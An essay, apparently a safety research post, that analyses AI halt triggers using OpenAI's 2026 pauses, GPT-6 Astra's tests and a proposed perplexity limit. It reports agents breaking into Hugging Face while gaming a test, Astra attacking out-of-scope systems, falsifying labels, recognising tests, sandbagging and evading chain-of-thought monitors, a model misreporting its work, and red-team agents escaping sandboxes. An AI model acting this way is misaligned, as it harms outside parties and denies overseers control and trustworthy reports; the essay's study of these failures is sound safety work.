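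How much this speeds up alignment research overall depends on the share of researchers' time that such work takes up. If the share is half and AI makes the work almost instantaneous, research goes about twice as fast, because the other half still takes as long as before. If the share is a fifth, research goes at most 1.25 times as fast. The experiments don't measure this share.

For open-ended research done by AI alone, U seems to be above Opus 4.8 and probably above GPT-5.6 Sol. But U requires only a material speed-up, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues might have greatly helped a person who chose the questions and told them when to start again. A researcher who no longer has to do the engineering can test more ideas. The study didn't measure how much that would help, because the agents worked without scientific guidance.

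Carlsmith has a more general reason to think that someone will probably have AIs capable of the necessary research before humans lose control. He expects any AI able to cause a loss of control to be able to do alignment research as well as the top human experts, partly because a rogue AI would eventually need to solve alignment for itself. This doesn't show that U is below C, because an AI might get past the existing safeguards well before it could take over. People also have to get AIs to do this research safely, and they may fail because alignment is a young field with few training examples, or because nobody does the tedious work of adapting AIs to it.

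The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found may partly be of that sort. It sounds fairly easy to teach an agent to use its whole budget, but much harder to teach it which ideas are worth another week of work. The group plans to repeat the study with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

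## GPT-6 Astra and the OpenAI pauses of 2026

None of the models in those research experiments had reached a level at which its developer had promised to halt development. GPT-6 Astra reached one in the late summer of 2026. OpenAI's framework called for halting development of any Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after declaring it Critical. The company also paused parts of its research several times between July and October. These events came closer than any earlier case to testing a halt trigger, but the worst failure of control happened before the trigger was met and did not involve Astra.

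### The July incident

From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to attack anyone outside the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained a limited amount of private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

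The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves were from those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade it and kept trying for days without improving their scores. They were only trying to pass a test, not rebelling as Rogero had imagined, and the safeguards still failed. The control limit C requires safeguards to hold against much worse behavior.

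Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, which was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol and which the company never meant to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did less, though they repeated part of the break-in and copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) quotes OpenAI's earlier description of Internal Model 1 as a "more capable pre-release model". That description led some people to suspect Astra until the company ruled it out.

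*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) states that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. Internal Model 1 cannot have been rated Critical either, because OpenAI calls Astra the first model it has designated at that level. Control therefore failed with models that OpenAI had not rated Critical, the level it had declared as its trigger.

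Internal Model 1 might have met the definition of Critical if anyone had assessed it, since it helped break into a real company without a person guiding it. In that case, a model had crossed the trigger by early July and nobody noticed. If the model was below Critical, then C was below the trigger, and a halt at Critical would have come too late. Either possibility is a problem for a proposal that relies on this threshold.

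OpenAI's partial defence is that it ran these tests with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. This is the company's own judgement, made when it already knew what to look for. If the company is right, the same model was below C in the product and above C in the laboratory. Research under an exemption would take place in the laboratory, so the lower limit there is the one that matters for a halt.

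The incident also showed that developers could underestimate capability by rating agents one at a time. OpenAI had meant most of these agents to work alone, but they found ways to share discoveries and divide the work, which OpenAI says took their abilities well beyond those of any single agent. Such an underestimate would add an unknown amount to the overshoot m in the condition on the trigger.

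OpenAI was also slow to recognize the extent of the problem. On 26 May, agents first gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended. One team saw some of this activity within days, but the leaders handling a related security problem in early July did not know how much had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first unintended access, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later. The worked example of overshoot left out this kind of delay, which came from OpenAI failing to understand evidence it already had.

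### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

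On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. In OpenAI's tests, Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In an expert-led assessment outside these benchmarks, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

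On 28 August, four days before this announcement, OpenAI had restarted the largest training run it was holding back. By the time it declared Astra Critical, it considered the safeguards good enough for release. The halt the framework requires for Critical models therefore never applied to Astra as a whole, because during the 25 days when the safeguards were unfinished, OpenAI officially classed Astra only as possibly Critical.

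It would be unfair to call this a trick, because OpenAI applied its strictest security to Astra in the meantime and delayed parts of its development, and because it takes time to establish what a model can do. However, the company decided both when the evidence was sufficient and when the safeguards were, so it could always arrange for the two to coincide. Under Karnofsky's rule, developers should assume a strong possibility that a model has the capability once no practical test can rule it out. The trigger date would then have been 7 August.

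The stops themselves are easier to follow side by side.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | How work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools that reach the internet | From late July | Job by job, as each met new security rules |
| Reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July incident | After work on isolation and monitoring |
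| Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | From 7 August, with many jobs still stopped on 18 August | As staff moved each job to a secured environment |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Once new safety and security requirements were in place |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | After OpenAI fixed flaws that its own agents had found |

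Misbehaviour set off both of the broad stops to reinforcement learning. The finding that Astra might be Critical led to narrower measures and contributed to the hold on the largest run. Incidents are useful triggers because they show that control has failed without anyone having to estimate C or argue over a benchmark. But they can only work as triggers while failures are survivable. Hugging Face recovered from the July attack, and anyone who waits for an incident before halting is assuming that the first one with a stronger model will be as mild.

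### What stopped for safety researchers

The July stop covered any frontier model in the research clusters that could run code or use tools connected to the internet. Much safety research now requires models that can do these things. For instance, the agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues wrote training code and ran it for up to two days. OpenAI could not have run such an experiment on its frontier models in the first days after the incident, even for safety research.

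OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company restored a limited and more secure way to run code "fairly quickly" and then decided case by case which jobs could resume. By mid-August a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to secured environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that other research and work on customer products continued.

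This is a kind of research exemption, in which safety work resumes first. Safety work still had to wait because the problem was containment, and an agent that might break out of its environment is just as dangerous when it is studying sycophancy as when it is learning to code. Even if a law exempted safety research from the first day of a halt, the research would stop if there was nowhere secure to do it. A developer who wants to use the exemption immediately has to build the secure environment beforehand.

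OpenAI estimated that ongoing monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored (the computing power that models use when they run). A team with a fixed amount of computing power would therefore get about 17% less work out of its agents, since 1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83. That loss is modest if a halt also moves computing power from capabilities research to alignment.

Responding to alerts also takes staff time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying. In the most serious cases, the system pages safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Up to an hour may therefore pass before anyone stops an agent, which is a long time for something that works at machine speed. Some of the staff on call are also the researchers whose work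 the pause was meant to help. Fortune cites experts who estimate that the computing used to investigate the July attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. The total cost is unknown.

Still, this work was useful. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered its riskiest work and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. Closing that gap should raise C. People could do this kind of work during any halt, and much of it doesn't require a very capable model.

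### Tests of Astra's behaviour

OpenAI reported that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mostly support this.

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on planted, off-limits systems during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% of runs | none |
| Attempts to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% of runs | 19% of runs |
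| Attempts to get around a second model that had refused an action | 5% of runs | none |
| Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags |

OpenAI created the off-limits systems in response to the events of July. It took the hardest problems from the test on which the earlier agents had cheated, and hid a second prize in a system that the model had no permission to touch. It says it didn't train Astra on this scenario, and it built the tests of refusals and warnings after Astra's training was complete. OpenAI ran these three tests without its product safeguards. It cautions that an attack rate of zero on two planted systems does not establish that Astra would respect every real-world boundary.

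In a harder test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the computers and websites, so Astra could not reach any real system. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked open-source projects outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet.

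The thirtyfold drop from a change in wording is encouraging because it suggests that Astra usually respects a clearly stated limit. However, in a sample of runs that were more likely to go wrong, Astra had always considered in its written reasoning what was in scope, and it still often went ahead. It frequently asked for permission, and sometimes carried on after receiving only an automated reply. The July agents had behaved similarly. One described an attack on Hugging Face as arguably unauthorised while planning to continue.

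Nobody could have predicted this from OpenAI's own test with off-limits systems, in which Astra made no attacks. Someone who had seen only that result would have been too confident that Astra would keep to its assigned task. Perhaps Astra had learned to avoid attacking test infrastructure but not to avoid attacking outsiders.

Two of the outside results concern the use of Astra as a researcher. AISI asked it to help with safety research in a simulated AI company and found no sabotage and very few refusals. Apollo Research gave it a simulated study of AI model welfare, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs.

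### What the testers could not establish

All of these results depend on Astra behaving the same way in tests as it would elsewhere. In 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated. At the next setting down, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo had three days with the model and could see its reasoning for only two of them. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

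AISI had a similar problem with the opposite result. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes pointed out real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it correctly believed the targets were fake, it may be less dangerous than the 12% suggests, but AISI could not tell whether that was the reason. AISI noted that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds, so a model that attacks only targets it believes are fake could still attack real ones.

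OpenAI tried to make its tests harder to recognise by replaying its own employees' past coding tasks. Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had shown such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is probably the best evidence that Astra behaves better in ordinary work. However, a model could have recognised a test without writing that down, and a catastrophe is more likely to start outside ordinary coding.

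Good behaviour matters less if safeguards can catch bad behaviour, but Astra's is harder to catch than earlier models'. OpenAI depends heavily on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour. When testers told Astra to underperform on evaluations, monitors designed to detect such sandbagging missed it. When they told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. Telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could also lead it to write less of it.

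Astra can also do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may be about ten times as long as before. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so for now it may be able to conceal only misbehaviour that needs little reasoning. If this trend continues, OpenAI expects soon to be much less confident that its current monitors would detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour.

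Monitors can also watch a model's actions, and OpenAI's tests indicate that this would be enough to catch many highly destructive acts. It is not enough to catch quiet failures, such as OpenAI's example of underperformance in AI safety research, because a model that deliberately does poor work looks like one that is bad at the work. Safety research, which a research exemption is meant to allow, is therefore among the hardest work to monitor.

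This suggests that C has no single value for Astra. OpenAI's safeguards might well stop a misaligned Astra from launching a conspicuous attack, but they would be less likely to stop it from wasting a year of alignment research. OpenAI regards the model's own alignment as the main protection in a large release and says there is no substitute for it. That may be sensible, but the case for releasing Astra then depends on Astra being well behaved, whereas people can safely use a model below C even if it isn't well behaved.

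### Two readings of the release

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow within days. OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. It had also trained Astra to refuse more often, so that in one set of tests Astra turned down 91.5% of disguised hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI extended its monitoring for misalignment to all outside customers who used Astra with tools.

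A favourable reading is that OpenAI noticed a dangerous capability, held back its largest run and the release for several weeks, built protections, and then kept a Critical model in use. A halt with a research exemption needs something like this to be possible, because the exemption would be worthless if people had to stop using every model that crossed a threshold.

An unfavourable reading, that OpenAI released a model whose safety its testers could not confirm, is also accurate. Apollo declined to draw a conclusion from its results, AISI was still running follow-up experiments, and OpenAI reported that its monitors had become less reliable.

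Failing to confirm that a model is safe does not show that it is dangerous. No test of this kind could have confirmed safety, and requiring such confirmation would also have ruled out GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse in most of OpenAI's comparisons. But the unfavourable reading seems right about the release. Three days is very little time to examine the first model to reach a company's highest threshold, and a longer delay would have cost OpenAI some revenue but let everyone learn more.

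The favourable reading is stronger for research. A research exemption would have let a few hundred people use Astra in a closed environment, under heavy monitoring, with no customers and no internet access. This would require much less of the safeguards than a public release, because strangers would have little chance to misuse the model and one failure would reach fewer systems. The remaining risk is quiet sabotage, and the testers found little sign of it when nobody asked for it. On this evidence, it would have been reasonable to use Astra for safety research in September, as long as people checked its work by some means other than reading its reasoning.

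A long period without accidents would not settle where C is, because Astra seems mostly not to have tried to get past its safeguards.

### The September pause

OpenAI judged its training environments secure enough to restart its largest run. Less than a month later, a research model gained limited internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models.

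Reports differ on the dates. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which fits an 11-day pause only if OpenAI waited more than two weeks before stopping. Both articles say the pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

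OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, got out of their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and has since barred internet access for frontier training.

This is a small example of the work a research exemption is meant to allow, in which AI agents make AI safer to use while training is paused. It went well partly because success was easy to judge by whether an agent could get out. In Carlsmith's terms, it was closer to a "number-go-up" task than to the conceptual research that worries him most.

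The exercise also showed how much now depends on monitoring. OpenAI said its agents had found no easy way to get online without the monitors noticing. That does not rule out harder routes, or routes that the monitors would notice. METR and Redwood Research then reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes.

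Training had been running again for three weeks by then. OpenAI alone decided that resuming was safe, as it had in August, and a binding halt would presumably need someone else to make that decision. Florida's attorney general did ask a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approved its guardrails, as thezvi recounts, though some lawyers and commentators doubted the case had merit.

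### GPT-6.1 Astra

In the same weeks, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models involved in the pause, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, that the model had become less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to proceed with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

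OpenAI withheld the model because it behaved worse than its predecessor, not because of its capabilities, so a halt trigger as defined here would not have detected the problem. The decision did not stop development. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and build later versions of GPT-6 from it.

The company's tests caught the problem and its managers acted on the results, which is a good sign. They had little reason not to, since customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work, and Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The decision would have been harder if customers had loved the model and it had misbehaved only where they couldn't see it. A model better at recognising tests might also have passed the ones the company used.

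Around this time, OpenAI published guidelines on what it should show before starting a training run. Ideally, it would have a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring, require senior leaders to approve a run, and give staff a chance to argue against it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that nobody knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those fields. thezvi thought the guidelines would greatly improve on current practice if the company followed them, but would still not be enough for a sufficiently advanced system.

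### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, together with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both are at Critical in cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first OpenAI release to reach High in AI self-improvement.

The company says it has applied its strongest safeguards yet to both models, with more monitoring and alignment checks. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

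thezvi's view is that OpenAI has no plan to fix this, and that its monitoring of reasoning will soon have little value where it matters. The first part seems too harsh, since OpenAI had said in September that it was studying the causes and looking at alternatives, such as monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. But two releases in a row had moved in the wrong direction, and GPT-6.2 Astra gives no sign that those alternatives had yet made up the loss.

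Meanwhile, the models were becoming more useful. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work at a computer, at less than a third of the cost.

The High level in self-improvement looked like a reasonable estimate of U. OpenAI's released models reached it 11 weeks after Astra's Critical designation. A strict halt at the Critical level in cybersecurity would therefore have stopped development at a model somewhat short of High in self-improvement, though that model could almost certainly have done the clearly scored work that Claude Opus 4.8 had already done. Halting 11 weeks later would have given researchers a better assistant that was also harder to monitor.

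## OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, five days after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree not to exceed a certain level of capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay published by OpenAI, he suggests defining this limit partly by how well a model predicts text, and keeping it in place until researchers can monitor AI much better than they can now. Pachocki's limit would apply to something closer to general ability, whereas OpenAI's Critical thresholds depend on particular skills, such as hacking. General ability might also better indicate how useful a model is.

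### How log-perplexity works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. They call this stage pretraining, and the result is a base model. To see how well it worked, they give the base model text that they kept out of its training and look up the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

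log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n,

where n is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first one.

Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. They add up to 2.30, and dividing by three gives a log-perplexity of about 0.77. Lower values are better, because a token adds nothing if the model gave it a probability of 100% and adds a lot if the probability was very low.

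A log-perplexity of 0.77 means the model did as well as if it had given every correct token a probability of e^(−0.77), or about 46%.

### The proposal and the two principles

Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and specifies what developers must achieve before exceeding it, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Further limits would follow. He also wants developers to have agreed, by the time anyone first uses the next generation of models, on how to evaluate those models and challenge their safety cases.

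Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that he gave neither a value nor a date for the first limit. For now, the proposal describes how a halt trigger could work but does not set one.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published two principles for such standards through OpenAI. The first would limit how smart AI becomes relative to people, with limits that can rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They would apply these limits even to perfectly aligned AI, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and think the test for passing the first threshold should be monitorability.

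The first principle goes further than Pachocki's essay, in which better monitoring is enough to move the limit. It is also harder to apply using perplexity, because people are probably worse than even quite old models at predicting the next token. No perplexity score therefore obviously corresponds to human intelligence, which makes it hard to measure how far ahead of humans an AI is.

Pachocki's limit would restrict which models developers build, and they could go on using any model that had not passed it. Safety researchers would therefore need no exemption, but neither would capabilities researchers, who could presumably keep looking for better pretraining methods on smaller models and save them until the limit moved. This could cause the sudden jump in capability at the end of a pause that Belrose worried about in 2023.

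### What appeared at each value

OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of training. Pachocki reports the following values. The middle column gives the corresponding typical probability of the correct token, calculated as in the example above.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
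| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| below 0.8 | above 45% | transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% | further abilities, not yet known |

In the middle column, a chatbot and a model that solves open math problems differ by about ten percentage points. Small improvements in prediction can evidently accompany very large changes in what a model can do.

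Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these log-perplexity values, and thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying, more sharply, that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted them. Researchers can forecast fairly well how far additional computing power will lower a model's log-perplexity, but they are much worse at forecasting which abilities will come with it. A regulator could therefore know that the next training run will reach 0.70 without knowing whether a model at that level is safe.

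It is also unclear how much of the change in ability is due to perplexity. thezvi doesn't doubt that OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics at about 0.76, but notes that everything about AI models has been improving, so two measures can change together without one causing the other.

### Whether one value separates useful from dangerous

Log-perplexity falls as models improve, so the limit would be a minimum. It is inside the window if models at that value are already useful and the safeguards can still control every model it allows. Pachocki's figures are not encouraging, because strong mathematics and strong hacking both appeared below 0.8. A limit at 0.8 would have held back both abilities, and a limit at 0.75 would have allowed both. Both also appeared in a single model, Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity and which scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath,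 a test of very difficult mathematics, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Mathematics differs from alignment research, and models became useful for some alignment research earlier. Claude Opus 4.8 could already fix well-defined alignment failures, but no log-perplexity has been published for it. The log-perplexity of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model can be roughly estimated. In late November, Microsoft reported a value of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data for its own base model, MAI-2 Base, and described this as in the same range as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

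Sol, at roughly 0.82, was not yet a good independent researcher. It did about as badly as Opus 4.8 when Kirgis and colleagues gave it an open-ended research question. But in July, agents running on Sol had already taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. With the safeguards OpenAI then had in its laboratory, models seem to have passed C before they reached U for open-ended research.

That is a rough comparison, based on another company's model and on safeguards that OpenAI has since improved. There might still be a value between 0.82 and 0.76 at which models are good at research and less good at hacking, but I don't expect a wide gap. Pretraining teaches a model about everything in its data, so anyone who wants a model that is good at research but poor at hacking has to shape it afterwards. OpenAI did some of this by training Astra to refuse hacking requests, which does not change the base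 model's log-perplexity.

Usefulness also depends on what happens after pretraining. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi says GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what its user wanted. He also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user intended it. These traits are a bad combination for alignment research, much of which is hard to grade. A model can have the log-perplexity of an excellent researcher and still need a lot of help to do excellent research.

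The strongest part of Pachocki's proposal may be its condition for moving the limit. If developers must first raise C by building better monitors, nobody has to find where C lies on the perplexity scale. Someone still has to choose the first limit, however. A limit of 0.70 would let developers build models well beyond GPT-6.2 Astra, whose misbehaviour is already harder for monitors to catch. A limit near today's best models would be safer, but OpenAI would have to accept it almost immediately, because its chart includes an internal model that is further along than Astra.

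Pachocki's own expectations are a reason to prefer the earlier limit. He expects that between 0.68 and 0.7, current methods of checking alignment will get worse and models will become more aware of when people are testing or training them. Developers would also have to test any new monitor on models that had not passed the limit, then rely on it for models that had. Relying on it in this way would be more reasonable if the next step were smaller.

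### Gains from later training

Log-perplexity helps limit overshoot because developers can calculate it throughout a pretraining run. They could stop within hours of reaching the limit instead of waiting two months for the next round of tests. During pretraining, the model hasn't started work as an agent and has had little opportunity to escape. The measurement is also less prone to under-elicitation, because the base model is trained to predict the next token.

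The problem with this limit is that a model can become much more capable after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity. On OpenAI's chart, thezvi observes, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little despite being released almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the move to reasoning models.

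That progress was large. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, gives OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini a score of 136.6 in September 2024 and GPT-5, which came before GPT-5.2, a score of 150 in August 2025. That is a rise of about 13 points in eleven months. Epoch AI puts the pace for models without reasoning at 6 points a year, so they would have needed more than two years to gain as much.

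Suppose that in 2023 every developer had agreed not to build a model with a log-perplexity below 0.90, slightly better than GPT-4's 0.91. If GPT-5.2's log-perplexity was no lower than 0.90, OpenAI could have built it without breaking the agreement, and a regulator watching only log-perplexity would have thought AI had hardly advanced.

These later gains add to the overshoot m, and they keep growing after the halt begins.

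Pachocki's answer is partly that he wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". He also sees pretraining as creating a model's abilities and later training as drawing them out. I think this view makes a limit harder to choose. If GPT-4's base model already had most of the abilities that reasoning models later showed, a safe limit has to allow for everything people might one day learn to draw out of a base model. Someone setting a limit in 2023 would have had to anticipate reasoning models.

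In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O’Shei (2026) proposes replacing perplexity with tests of whether a model completes tasks, respects the limits of its access and behaves safely in an isolated environment, because perplexity cannot show what an agent will do with access to real systems. These tests would detect gains from later training, but they also bring back the problems of under-elicitation and sandbagging. It seems better to use both perplexity and these tests, and to halt when either reaches its limit.

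A limit on computing power, the most familiar alternative, would miss gains from using that power more efficiently, which seem to account for much of the recent acceleration. thezvi quotes a METR employee, speaking personally under the name Tenobrus, who is unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than computing power alone.

### Comparing and checking the figures

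Even two equally good base models can have different log-perplexities, because companies use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose one model's tokenizer cuts a passage into 1,000 tokens and another's cuts it into 800 longer ones. If both models have a total error of 800 on the passage, the first has a log-perplexity of 0.8 and the second 1.0. On OpenAI's scale, the first would look like a strong modern model and the second like GPT-3.5.

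Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests reporting bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total error by the size of the text in bytes, which is the same however the text is split. If the passage in the example is 4,000 bytes long, both models score about 0.29 bits per byte.

The same problem might affect OpenAI's own chart. thezvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produced fewer, longer tokens, later models would look worse than they were, and some of the apparent standstill between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would not be real. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it had little test data.

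The choice of text also matters. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) criticises the common practice of reporting perplexity on one mixed body of text, and introduces a benchmark that measures it separately across hundreds of kinds of language. OpenAI's figures come only from its own code. Pachocki says he chose it because it is what the company relies on most, and concedes that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. How well a model predicts code is probably also a better guide to its hacking ability than to its ability to do conceptual alignment research. A low perplexity might then be better evidence of whether a model is dangerous than of whether it could help with that research.

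A binding limit would also change developers' incentives. Until now they have tried to make perplexity as low as possible. Under a limit, a company could gain by making its model look worse, for instance by excluding text that resembles the test from its training data. The model might then predict that kind of text badly and still be very capable in other areas.

Another difficulty Pachocki lists is that nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach. All text is partly unpredictable, so this floor is above zero, and he expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach it. If the floor were 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove about 27% of the remaining reducible error. If it were 0.65, the same step would remove about 64%. Evenly spaced limits could therefore allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

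Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's measurements, because the test data is private company code. Publishing it would not help for long, since developers could then train on it. Microsoft could compare its model directly only because OpenAI gave it access to the data and the two companies use the same tokenizer. Suleyman calls that access a special case. Pachocki thinks developers can find ways to compare base models once they have agreed to be open about them. One way might be for an independent auditor to keep a secret collection of text and test every company's models on it. The auditor would also need a way to check that each company had handed over its best model.

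### Who has agreed

Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". Ajeya Cotra of METR considers perplexity a natural measure to track and build limits on, and hopes that other companies will publish their perplexity figures, as Microsoft has for one model. But Suleyman endorsed OpenAI's openness and better coordination on pacing without accepting a limit, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had agreed to one.

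Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether Anthropic and open-weight model developers would accept a shared cap. thezvi reports that Anthropic prefers capability tests but has not named a measure to use instead. He wants Anthropic to publish its figures, though he thinks securities law may prevent this before 14 December because the company only recently went public.

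Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that OpenAI also published its figures to stay in the news and to make itself the standard against which others are compared. That may be true, since a company that is ahead on a measure has an obvious reason to promote it. But competitors can also learn from the figures how far ahead OpenAI is, which it had previously kept to itself.

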